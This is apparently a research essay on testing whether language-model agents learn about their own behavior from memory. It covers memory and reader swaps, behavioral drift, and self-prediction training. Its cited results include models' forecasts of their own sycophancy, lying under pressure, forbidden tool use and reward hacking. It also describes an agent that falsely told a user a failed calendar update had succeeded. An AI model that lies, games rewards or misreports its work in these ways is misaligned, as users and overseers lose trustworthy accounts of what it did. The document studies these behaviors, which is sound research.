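For an experiment, it is safer to save a copy of the agent before it gains the experience and use that copy as the version without memory. Then nobody has to hunt for leftover traces. (Memory kept as internal states needs its own kind of reset.)

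Researchers could also remove the episodes and the summaries separately. If the forecasts get worse only when both are gone, the agent had stored the same knowledge twice. If removing only the summaries makes them worse, the agent probably wasn't using its episodes, much as Klein believes people don't use theirs when they judge their traits. And if the forecasts stay accurate without either, the agent didn't need the record for this behavior, though it might for another.

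### Does the prediction change when the behavior does?

Accuracy about a stable trait is weak evidence of learning from experience. If a model has given in to users 20% of the time ever since its training, its forecast of 20% could come from the training prior, from working it out on the spot, or from the record. K.R. would have looked self-aware if her personality hadn't changed. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews the idea that people with Alzheimer's disease often overlook their difficulties because they can't store new information about how well they perform, so they judge themselves by what they used to be able to do.

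A better test is to change the behavior and see whether the predictions change too. Juskenaite and colleagues propose this for patients. If someone could describe their new personality immediately after it changed, before they had time to learn about it, the description would have to come from introspection. With a language model, researchers could attach an adapter that makes it give in to users 60% of the time instead of 20%. Then, before it has any new episodes in memory, they could ask it to predict how often it will give in.

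They could also ask how often the model gave in before the change. This question tests more than memory, because people answer such questions partly from their present point of view. In *I would not have done that*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments at Oxford and Stanford with 500 people in total. In the first, people searched for black squares in a grid while trying to avoid white ones. About two minutes after finishing the first grid, they could earn up to $2 by repeating their guesses exactly. They had touched 13.8 white squares on average but repeated only 8.6 such mistakes.

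Another game had people choose one of three boxes in each of 60 rounds. The box in one position never contained a prize, and they gradually learned to avoid it. When they later had to repeat their choices, they got 70% of the winning ones right and 63% of the losing ones. When they misremembered a winning choice, they had two wrong boxes to pick from, and they picked the one that never had a prize only 40% of the time. They also favored boxes with higher numbers, which meant larger prizes. Sawa and colleagues conclude that people combine what they remember deciding with what they think they would have decided and what they would decide now. This effect doesn't always appear. In the grid game, learning a hidden rule didn't measurably change how many mistakes people reproduced.

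A language model without a usable record might do the same thing and describe its past by working out what it would do today. Asking about both the past and the future would reveal this. In the example with the adapter, the pure cases would look like this:

| Source of the answer | "How often did you give in before?" | Forecast right after the change | Forecast after 80 new episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
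| Original training prior | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Working it out on the spot | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Experience record | 20% | 20% | 40% to 60% |

Only the record leads to both a correct answer about the past and a forecast that changes later. The forecast should be wrong right after the adapter changes the model's behavior, because the model hasn't had a chance to learn about the change. If the forecast is correct immediately, its accuracy didn't come from the record. The adapter may have also changed the model's expectations of itself, or the model may be simulating what it would do.

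The range in the last cell depends on how the model treats old episodes. Suppose its record has 80 episodes from before the change, in which it gave in 16 times, and 80 from after, in which it gave in 48 times. Counting them all gives 64 out of 160, or 40%, while counting only the new ones gives 60%. After only 20 new episodes at the same rate, the full count would give 28%. A model whose forecast changes slowly may therefore be using its whole record, including the part that is no longer true, rather than ignoring it.

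## What does swapping the memory or its reader show?

Researchers can also keep a full record in memory but change whose record it is or which model reads it. In a memory swap, a model forecasts its own behavior from the record of another model or of another copy of itself. If its forecast moves toward what that model or copy did, the record is shaping the forecast, which supports the source claim. In a reader swap, the record stays the same, but a second model uses it to forecast the first model's behavior. If the second model's forecast is just as accurate, the test does not support the access claim.

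The two tests are independent, so there are four possible results:

| | An outsider with the same record does as well | The model does better than the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts follow the record | The model has learned from its record, as anyone could | It has learned from its record and adds something private |
| Forecasts ignore the record | It relies on what it knows about AI systems in general | It probably works out its behavior on the spot |

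### Giving an agent its twin's record

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example has a twin, a copy with identical weights that has worked elsewhere. The agent expects its tool to succeed 80% of the time, holds that view as firmly as if it had seen ten attempts, and really succeeds 50% of the time. The twin used the same tool in a newer codebase and succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. Researchers replace the agent's log with the twin's, leave out anything that would identify the codebase, and ask the agent how often it will succeed on its next jobs. The forecast is now

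(8 + 18) / (10 + 20) = 26/30 = 0.87.

| Record in memory | Forecast | Error (true rate 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Its own, 10 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Its twin's, 18 of 20 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

The twin's record has made the agent's forecast less accurate than it was with no record. Lower accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the agent used the record, because unfamiliar text might also have distracted it. But a distracted agent has no particular reason to become more optimistic. The researchers can predict the direction of the error before they ask for the forecast, and a shift in that direction is hard to explain unless the agent is using the twin's results.

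With several twins, they can also measure how much the agent relies on its record. If the borrowed logs show 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 successes in 20 attempts, the forecasts will be 33%, 47%, 60%, 73% and 87%. Each rise of 20 points in the log's success rate raises the forecast by about 13 points, a slope of 2/3. In this model of learning, the slope s is n/(k + n), where n is the number of attempts in the log and k is the weight of the prior. Rearranging gives

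k = n(1 − s)/s = 20 × (1/3)/(2/3) = 10,

which is the weight the agent started with. An agent that ignores its log has a slope of 0, and one that simply repeats the log's success rate has a slope of 1. An agent that only becomes more cautious when it reads about failures would give roughly the same forecast for all five logs, since each contains some failures.

Swapping in a twin's log can make the agent's forecasts more accurate even though the agent hasn't learned more about itself. If the twin had 8 successes in 20, the agent would forecast 16/30, or 53%, which is closer to the truth than the 60% it forecasts from its own log. The agent was too optimistic to begin with, and the twin's slightly worse results cancel more of that optimism. Researchers should therefore measure how closely the forecasts follow the borrowed record, as well as how accurate they are.

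If the agent knows that the swapped-in log belongs to a twin in another codebase, it has good reason to give that log less weight, so a weak response wouldn't show that it ignores its own log. The agent may also recognize a different model's log by its style or choice of tools. Using a twin's log mostly avoids this problem, but the twins' results may be too similar for the swap to change much. Only the predictor should get the borrowed log, because an actor that reads it may pick up the other agent's habits.

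The best evidence from this kind of swap comes from training rather than from readable logs. Two models that Kim and Moon trained on a weaker model's results came to underestimate themselves. A swap should produce errors in this direction, though these concern only the overall level of the forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar showed models each other's histories, but always asked about the model that the history came from. This swapped the reader but didn't test whether a model would mistake another model's record for a description of itself.

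### Giving the record to another model

In their experiment, a model might see how often it gave in to users on questions about astronomy and law, then forecast how often it will give in on chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with these histories (+0.28) than the models themselves (+0.19), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.19 for the difference.

The lead varies a lot between behaviors:

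| Behavior | The model itself | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure | +0.21 | +0.66 |
| Handing customers over to a human | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Using forbidden tools | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Demographic bias | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Exam accuracy | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Reward hacking | +0.44 | +0.48 |
| Sycophancy | +0.38 | +0.37 |
| Breaking airline policy | +0.15 | −0.12 |

The simple average of these gaps is 0.10, but it falls to 0.05 without the lying test, which has only nine test conditions. I am therefore cautious about concluding that outsiders read these records better. More importantly, the models had no visible advantage in reading their own records.

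Sonnet 4 may also just be a better forecaster, or more willing to predict bad behavior. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models, refused to answer the history question about forbidden tools when its reasoning was off. A model could have private information about itself and still predict its own behavior less accurately than an outsider with these advantages.

To deal with this, Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read the histories of all six, which gives 36 pairs of reader and subject. They used five evaluations. Since every model appears both as a reader and as a subject, a model that is unusually good at forecasting or unusually hard to predict doesn't distort the overall comparison. Readers reached an average correlation of +0.24 with their own histories and +0.25 with other models' histories. On each evaluation, the average advantage from reading one's own history was between −0.06 and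 +0.02. (These figures come from the conditions that the researchers used to develop their methods, so they aren't directly comparable with the +0.19 and +0.28 above.)

Telling the model that the history was its own also made little difference. The researchers changed the instructions to present the record as another AI model's, name that model, and add that the rates were real measurements. When the named model was the reader itself, the correlation changed by only −0.01, and the new version did better in 13 of 30 cases. This suggests that models treat the record as ordinary data. However, the test changed several parts of the instructions at once, and it didn't include the reverse case of telling a model that another model's history is its own.

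Finally, a reader might do well with a history only because it already knew a lot about the model. The researchers therefore compared how much each kind of reader improved when it received the history. The six models improved by 0.13 with their own histories and by 0.24 with one another's, while Sonnet 4 improved by 0.08. The 0.13 figure leaves out cases where a model had given the same answer for every condition, which the researchers think makes it too high, if anything. So the models don't seem to have gained more from their own histories than outsiders did.

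A reader swap is harder to interpret if the readers can also see the test questions. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models exam questions and asked how a named model would do, the forecasts fit the forecaster's own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Apparently a model bases its forecast partly on trying the question itself, whichever model the forecast is about. This gives it some private information about its own performance, but it also uses that information to forecast other models. So if readers see both the record and the test questions, a model could predict its own results better than an outsider could without reading the record any better. To rule this out, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with the questions hidden.

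### Do trained models have an advantage with themselves?

Reading a short history might not be enough to bring out private knowledge. Another approach is to train two models on many examples of one model's behavior, and then test which of them predicts it better. Binder and colleagues did this with questions about a model's next response, such as what its second character would be. They used up to 30,000 training examples and tested the models on six sets of tasks that they had left out of the training. The table shows how often the forecasts were right:

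| | Llama 3.1 70B predicts | GPT-4o predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's behavior | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's behavior | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. General ability can't explain this, because the stronger model would then have been better at predicting both. A lack of examples doesn't seem to explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at around 35%.

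The trained models could also estimate probabilities that their training examples hadn't stated. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, but the training examples gave only the most likely answer. Binder and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with the true probabilities on a task like this and found that Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training. A different model trained to predict Llama's answers had an average error of 21.3.

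Another experiment changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behavior had changed, its forecasts of that behavior matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. This looks more like working out the answer on the spot than remembering a description of itself, because the model had no record of its new behavior.

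The advantage disappeared when the models predicted a behavior that developers care about more, whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Both did much better than the 50% expected from guessing, so another model could learn to predict this behavior about as well as Llama could. The models also failed to predict features of their longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. That makes sense if they predict themselves by simulating the response, since a whole story is hard to simulate in one step.

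### How similar should the outsider be?

Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o predicts Llama simply because the two models are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and argue that a fair test needs to compare the model with other models that closely resemble it.

Researchers gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". For each pair, they calculated how much more likely a model was to write one sentence than the other. They also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model can access its own tendencies, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model. The comparison included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used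 at the start of training.

A model's answers tended to match the probabilities of similar models more closely than those of dissimilar ones. But once Song and colleagues accounted for similarity, they found no further advantage for a model paired with itself.

This doesn't refute the training results, because Song and colleagues tested models that were not trained in self-prediction. Before such training, Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves no better, or only slightly better, than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Self-prediction may also work by running the same computation that produces the behavior, and a near-identical model can run almost the same computation. If the outsider were a perfect copy, the model could never show an advantage, however well it knew itself. I think the right outsider depends on what one wants to know. A developer choosing between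 asking an agent and asking an independent monitor should compare the agent with that monitor, while a researcher studying how self-prediction works should also include closely related models.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In the experiment closest to ordinary behavior, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what that answer would be. Qwen's predictions were fully correct 83.4% of the time and Llama's 58.1%. Without training, Qwen managed only 8.9%, so it had to learn to express whatever advantage it had.

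Qwen was also better, by 64.0% to 54.1%, at predicting the effects of replacing some of its own internal states. But another experiment gives some support to the similarity argument. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe which inputs activate particular internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B itself at 76.2. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but improved to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the smaller model's internal states into a form closer to the 70B model's own. For this task, having similar internal states seems to matter more than being the same model.

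*Would this change your answer?* tested self-prediction on a wider range of behavior and found no advantage. Its examples came from real conversations in which a model had done something unexpected. In one, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A model that understands why it made the mistake should be able to predict that this edit would matter.

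The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples of how such edits affected Qwen, then separately trained both models on examples of how the edits affected Llama. They tested each pair on more than 1,300 new examples. Both times, the outsider, meaning the model trained on the other's behavior, did as well as the model trained on its own. The models came from the same two families and were the same size as in the experiment with hints, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the different results. The researchers suggest that a model's advantage over an outsider may be fragile, or that models need more examples when the behavior is so varied. A model may have to learn the general patterns in its behavior before any private information can help.

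Findings about explanations conflict in a similar way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Other models then predicted the first model's behavior less well. The original explanations were also more useful for Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before they answer, so access to such reasoning can't fully explain the advantage. But in *Would this change your answer?*, explanations by models without special training didn't help others predict their behavior. The first study looked at decisions based on tables of data, and the second at odd behavior in open-ended conversations.

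The evidence for an advantage is strongest when a model predicts a short answer to a question it can see, which fits the idea of self-simulation. Self-simulation doesn't explain every result, since Qwen had a large advantage with hints and Llama had none when users challenged its answers. Still, none of these training experiments shows that a model learns more from a record of its past than an outsider does.

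### Why can a model learn from a record that anyone can read?

A model can learn about itself from experience without having an advantage over outsiders. The reader swap compares two readers of the same record, so it can't show what either would have predicted from a different record.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* gives an example of this distinction. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but they haven't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. They have still learned something about themselves, and would have said something else if the thermometer had shown a different number.

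The paper defines introspection as a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, reading a log of twenty attempts doesn't count, since a simple program can count the successes with less computation. In the paper's experiment, four models wrote a sentence and then judged their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. They nearly always answered "high" after a sentence meant to be crazy and "low" after a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, so they seem to have relied on the text, which anyone could see.

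People may learn about themselves in the same way. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, when people's inner feelings are weak or unclear, they infer their attitudes from their own behavior, much as an observer would. Someone who is asked whether they like brown bread might say they must, since they're always eating it. A friend who has shared their meals could reach the same conclusion, but the person may still have learned something about themselves from what they ate.

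Bem also tried something like a reader swap. In a well-known experiment, students did a boring task and then were paid $1 or $20 to tell someone that it was fun. The students paid $1 said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid $20 did. Bem described the situation to outsiders, who guessed the same pattern from what a student had done and been paid. This fits the idea that the students inferred their attitudes from their behavior, but doesn't prove it, because the students and the outsiders could have reached the same answer in different ways.

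Likewise, a model that is only as accurate as an outsider may still have private information that makes up for weaker forecasting skills. Researchers could use a partial correlation, like the one for the cross-model mean, to check whether the model's forecast adds anything to the combined forecasts of several outsiders. If it doesn't, the developer can ask the outsiders instead.

### Notes about the task

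Much of what agents store is useful to any model that reads it because it describes the task rather than the agent. A note such as "run the setup script before the tests" could help a different model that has never seen the codebase. If borrowed notes improve a model's results, this shows that the notes contain useful advice, but not that either model has learned about itself.

Reading another agent's notes can make an agent look more self-aware without changing its forecast. Suppose a new agent expects to succeed 80% of the time but succeeds only 50%. After it reads the notes, it avoids common mistakes and succeeds 80% of the time. Its forecast error has fallen from 30 points to zero, though it still predicts 80%.

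Notes about questions that have no answer cause a similar problem. Suppose an assistant has recorded that a company's handbook doesn't give a limit for hotel expenses. When someone asks about the limit, the assistant correctly predicts that it won't be able to answer. Another model with the same note would make the same prediction, because both have learned a fact about the handbook. The correct prediction therefore doesn't show that the assistant knows its own limits.

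An agent may well do better with its own notes than with another model's, but this wouldn't show privileged access either, because its own notes are more likely to cover the mistakes it tends to make, mention the tools it uses, and leave out what it already knows. To find out whether an agent has learned about itself, researchers could keep the advice about the task the same and swap only the record of successes and failures. If the agent's forecasts then change to follow the borrowed record, the advice can't explain the change.

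## What if the memory changes the behavior it describes?

If the actor and the predictor both read the record, it can change what the actor does. Suppose a model gives in to users 20% of the time, and researchers give it a made-up record in which it gave in during 12 of 20 conversations. The predictor reads the record and forecasts 60%. The actor reads it too, imitates the behavior it describes, and gives in 55% of the time. The forecast is off by only 5 points, but the model has learned nothing true about how it used to behave.

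Behavioral drift is a change in a model's behavior caused by the memory or training meant to inform the model about that behavior. It can make a false record true or a true record false.

### Why would a model imitate its own record?

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the context window, and their own past actions look much like examples. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents copy their earlier responses even when they should be trying something new. In identical situations, agents with a longer history copied more.

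In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in agents with long-term memory. They studied three agents: one queries medical records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Before each task, the agent retrieves the most similar tasks from its memory and reads what it did then. The more similar the old task was to the new one, the more similar the agent's new output was to the stored one. The researchers call this experience-following.

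That correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The effect of bad records is more convincing. The medical agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 records. When it stored every attempt, right or wrong, its memory grew to 2,411 records and it answered 13.0% correctly. When it stored only correct attempts, it answered 38.9% correctly.

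A record of failures can cause more failures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by inserting errors into a model's history during a long task. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. If an agent reads about its past failures and predicts more of them, the prediction may come true partly because reading the record made the agent more likely to fail.

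Reading earlier mistakes can also make a model more confident. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered hard multiple-choice questions after seeing wrong answers from the user or from their own earlier turns. The models became more certain of their answers after seeing earlier ones, even wrong ones. More than 75% of their errors also repeated a wrong answer they had seen. With one earlier error and three wrong options, chance would give about 33%.

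Labeling the failures doesn't reliably solve this. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft of a solution to a number puzzle. Even when a model correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the draft generally still influenced the structure of its new attempt. In those cases, some Nemotron models partly recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without a draft.

### Do models pick up another model's habits?

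Copying is easier to detect when the history comes from a model with different habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used the linked shopping, travel and web-search tasks from MemoryArena. One model, the source, completed the first quarter, half or three quarters of a series. Another model, the recipient, then took over with the source's full history, including its reasoning. The researchers compared the recipient's behavior on the remaining tasks with its behavior on those tasks when it had done the whole series itself.

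They measured features such as the number of words in a search. Let v_X be the source's average with its own history, v_Y the recipient's average with its own history, and v_XY the recipient's average with the source's history. The shift is

(v_XY − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y).

The value is 0 if the recipient behaves as it normally does and 1 if it matches the source. A negative value means the recipient moved away from the source, and a value above 1 means it moved past the source.

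In the shopping tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B normally used 3.82 words per search, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.18. With the larger model's history, the small model used about 7.92 words, which closed 94% of the gap. With the small model's history, the larger model used about 4.5 words, which closed 85% of the gap. The larger model also mentioned checking its work less often, at almost exactly the small model's rate.

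The recipients also mostly did better with a stronger model's history and worse with a weaker model's. This might only be because the stronger model had succeeded more often in earlier sessions, for example by making correct purchases that later ones depended on. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of runs in which the recipient's own history and the inherited one had the same outcome in every earlier session.

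The pattern remained in the matched runs. Across models and tasks, the source's advantage over the recipient correlated with the change in the recipient's results at 0.91, compared with 0.93 in all runs. However, the changes were smaller in the matched runs, and two histories with the same outcomes can still contain different useful information. The study also doesn't prove that the copied habits caused the change in results.

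If reading a memory changes how the model behaves, its self-predictions can be wrong even if the predictor reads its record perfectly. A predictor that counts successes will make the same forecast from two histories with the same outcomes, but the actor may succeed more often after reading one than after reading the other.

The models copied less when the researchers replaced the full history with a short summary of each session. The shift in search length fell from 0.94 to −0.17 for the small model and from 0.85 to 0.46 for the larger one. Removing only the source's reasoning reduced the shift less, to 0.44 and 0.70 respectively.

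But summaries can change behavior in other ways. In the web-search tasks, the small Qwen model normally made about three searches per session and the large one about four. With summaries of each other's work, they made about eight and ten. Both simply searched more, but the shifts of 4.04 and −3.93 could make it look as if the small model had moved far past the large one's usual behavior, and the large one sharply away from the small one's. Researchers should therefore report the raw averages along with the shift.

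### Can a record of success cause failure?

An agent may fail because it remembers succeeding with a method that no longer works. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a calendar, a to-do list or an email service, then changed one detail of the service without announcing it. In one case, a field called "attendees" became "guests". The agent's current instructions for the tool listed the new name, but the agent still used the old one. The service accepted the request and stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that everything had worked.

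Agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of such tasks when the documentation was complete, so the change hadn't made the tasks very hard. The experienced agents had stopped checking the documentation first. They searched it before trying to change anything in at most 6% of their runs, whether or not their experience was still valid.

More experience made this worse. The table compares the agents' success rates with what the formula from the earlier worked example would forecast, starting from a belief of 80% that counts as much as ten attempts:

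| Earlier successes in memory | Forecast from the formula | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/11 = 82% | 46% |
| 3 | 11/13 = 85% | 33% |
| 10 | 18/20 = 90% | 26% |

Xu and colleagues didn't ask the agents for forecasts, so the middle column is hypothetical, but it shows how a longer record could make an agent both more confident and less successful. A predictor would need to anticipate that the actor will trust its record too much, and it can't learn that by counting successes.

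An artificial log that shows a careful agent can make the agent reading it careful, even if the researchers only meant to change the number of successes. In the same experiment, agents that had done the earlier task themselves checked the stored result of their next attempt 30% of the time. When the researchers wrote the log of the earlier task and included such a check, the agents checked 84% of the time, and their success rate after the change rose from 46% to 88%. When the researchers left the check out, 17% checked.

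### Does reading about itself change a model?

A record may also contain a description of the model, such as "I am cautious and prefer exact figures". In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models write descriptions of themselves, then gave each description to a fresh copy of the model that wrote it. The copy answered 110 two-option questions about its preferences, such as whether it would rather use a memorable rounded figure in a headline or the awkward exact one.

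The researchers scored how closely the copy's choices matched the model's usual choices, meaning those it made when told only to be a helpful assistant. This score, called fidelity, is 1 if the copy chooses each option exactly as often as the model usually does, and 0 if it always makes the opposite choice. It is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the questions. If the model always chooses one option and the copy chooses it three times in four, fidelity on that question is about 0.86.

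| What the model read before the questions | Fidelity to its usual choices |
|---|---|
| The generic instruction again | 0.979 |
| Nothing | 0.960 |
| About 500 words of unrelated prose | 0.943 to 0.954 |
| Another model's self-description | 0.926 |
| Its own self-description | 0.918 |

The model's self-description changed its choices modestly more than unrelated prose did. The difference was statistically clear against encyclopedia-style prose of 500 words or more, borderline against descriptions of everyday scenes, and absent at 100 words. Another model's self-description had almost the same effect, so the change probably didn't depend on the model reading about itself. Self-descriptions also contain instructions and first-person language, which might explain why they had more effect than unrelated prose, such as text about ocean currents.

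Lists of past choices lowered fidelity more than self-descriptions did. When three of the models read up to 90 of their own choices on other questions, their fidelity fell to between 0.81 and 0.82, compared with about 0.90 when they read their self-descriptions. Part of the drop was an unintended effect of the formatting. Each line of the list put the chosen option first, and models given 30 such lines chose whichever option came first 62.7% of the time, up from 49.5%.

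Many of the choices on these lists were also unreliable, because the models had often changed their answers when the options were in a different order. When Babu and colleagues randomized the order on the list and used more stable questions, fidelity rose to 0.869, still well below the models' score with no list. These are choices between short phrases, so the effect on behavior such as lying or giving in to users could be larger or smaller.

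Restoring a model's original self-description may not undo the effects of changing it. In one run reported in *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's self-description, let the agent collect 50 memories, and then restored the original description. The agent's behavior stayed almost as far from its starting point as it had been before the restoration. The memories may have preserved the change, but adding any 50 memories could also have altered the agent's responses. Clearing the memory as well can't show which explanation is right, because a model that keeps no other information between calls would then receive the same input as at the start in either case.

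### What happens when a model trains on its own record?

When developers put a record into the weights, they change the same numbers that produce the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with four models. They focused on how much more often a model endorses something when doing so means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". If a model endorses a trait in 70% of questions where that takes a "yes" and 50% where it takes a "no", the gap is 20 percentage points. This gap differs a lot between models, so a model can't predict its own gap well from general knowledge of AI systems.

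During training, each model saw a few questions of one kind and had to say how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was its own measured rate. The researchers then tested the models on 40 categories of question that they had left out of the training, and correlated the gaps the models predicted with the measured ones:

| | Before training, with its behavior then | After training, with its new behavior | After training, with its old behavior | Change in the gap |
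|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

All four models became much better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed their behavior. Afterward, Qwen's forecasts fit its old behavior better than its new behavior. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, which changed most, still partly describes its old behavior. That is hard to reconcile with the Llama row, where the forecasts fit the new behavior better. The row calls for some caution, also because the researchers measured Llama's new behavior on fewer questions than Gemma's or Qwen's.

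Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Suppose a model gives in to users 20% of the time, and training it to state this makes it give in 30% of the time. They could go back to the original model and train it to say 30%, but that might produce a model that gives in 33% of the time. They would have to repeat this until the model's behavior matched its training data, which might never happen. They ran only one round.

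Training can also improve a model's forecasts by making its behavior more typical. If a model forecasts what AI systems usually do, and training makes it behave more like them, the forecast becomes more accurate without any new self-knowledge. In that case, the cross-model mean should become more accurate too. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's forecasts and its behavior rose by 0.408 after training. The correlation for the cross-model mean rose by 0.119, which leaves

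0.408 − 0.119 = 0.289

as the part that seems specific to Gemma. This is a rough correction, since correlations don't add up like quantities. The other three models kept gains of 0.07 to 0.14 after the same subtraction, but the study's own reliability filter rejects the bias measurements for two of them as too noisy.

The gain was also narrow. Gemma's forecasts of its sycophancy got worse, falling from −0.11 to −0.34, and its average over four evaluations rose only from +0.03 to +0.07. Training on a behavioral record can evidently teach a model something about itself, but mostly about the kind of behavior in the record.

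### How can researchers separate knowledge from changed behavior?

They can vary the predictor's memory and the actor's memory separately. Let S(p, a) be the accuracy of predictor p's forecast of actor a's behavior. The subscript M means that a run has the memory and 0 means that it doesn't. A naive experiment compares a model that has memory throughout with one that has none, so it measures

S(p_M, a_M) − S(p_0, a_0).

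This gain has two parts:

- S(p_M, a_M) − S(p_0, a_M) is knowledge. The actor stays the same and only the predictor gains the memory.
- S(p_0, a_M) − S(p_0, a_0) is changed behavior. The forecast stays the same and only the actor gains the memory.

Take the coding agent that expects to succeed with a tool 80% of the time but really succeeds 50% of the time. Its memory contains a log of results and some advice about the tool. The advice raises its success rate to 60%. After reading the log, it forecasts 45%. If accuracy is one minus the size of the error, the scores are:

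| | Actor without memory (succeeds 50%) | Actor with memory (succeeds 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor without memory (forecasts 80%) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Predictor with memory (forecasts 45%) | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The naive gain is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. Knowledge accounts for 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 and changed behavior for 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Two thirds of the apparent improvement in self-knowledge came from the agent getting better at its tasks, which brought its success rate closer to the 80% it had always predicted.

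The split depends on the order of subtraction. If the researchers give the memory to the predictor first, knowledge accounts for 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 and changed behavior for 0.85 − 0.95 = −0.10. The total is still 0.15, but the agent now seems to have learned a lot from the memory, and the change in behavior seems to have reduced accuracy. The two splits differ because the change in behavior raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, which is closer to the forecast of 80% but further from the forecast of 45%. The splits would agree only if the change in behavior affected the accuracy of both forecasts equally.

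Both orders are valid, because they answer different questions. A developer whose agent will work with its memory should use the first order, which measures how much the log helps forecast that agent's behavior. Someone who wants to know how well the log describes the agent that produced it should use the second, because that agent worked without the advice. Researchers should report all four scores. This takes no extra runs, since the naive experiment already requires both forecasts and both measurements of behavior.

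Blandfort and Pawar's training results include three of the four scores. The missing one compares the untrained model's forecasts with the trained model's behavior, so only the second order is possible. For Gemma, knowledge raised the score by 0.942 − 0.761 = 0.181 and changed behavior raised it by 0.949 − 0.942 = 0.007, so nearly all of the improvement on this one narrow task came from better forecasts. For Qwen, knowledge added 0.187, but changed behavior canceled about half of that gain.

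The fourth score also exposes the made-up log of 12 failures to stand firm in 20 conversations. Suppose that without the log, the model correctly forecasts that it will give in 20% of the time. An actor that has read the log gives in 55% of the time, and the log raises the predictor's accuracy for that actor from 0.65 to 0.95. This gain counts as 0.30 of knowledge under the first order of subtraction. The forecast is useful because it correctly anticipates the log's effect on the actor. But for an actor that never saw the log, the log lowers the predictor's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.60, because it was never a true account of what the model had done.

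## How can a test use behavior that training could not reveal?

Researchers can also test for learning from experience by giving a model a behavior that it couldn't have known about from its training. The model should be unable to predict this behavior without a record, so if it predicts correctly once it has one, the record is the most likely reason. Such behaviors are surprisingly hard to find, because "never trained on" can mean two different things.

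### Two meanings of "never trained on"

A behavior is undescribed if no text in the training data describes it. It is untrained if training didn't produce it. A behavior can be one without being the other:

| | Training data describes it | Training data doesn't describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Training produced it | Giving in to users, which many papers discuss | A random preference that researchers taught through examples |
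| Something else produced it | The well-known faults of a popular search tool | A tool failure rate that researchers drew at random after training |

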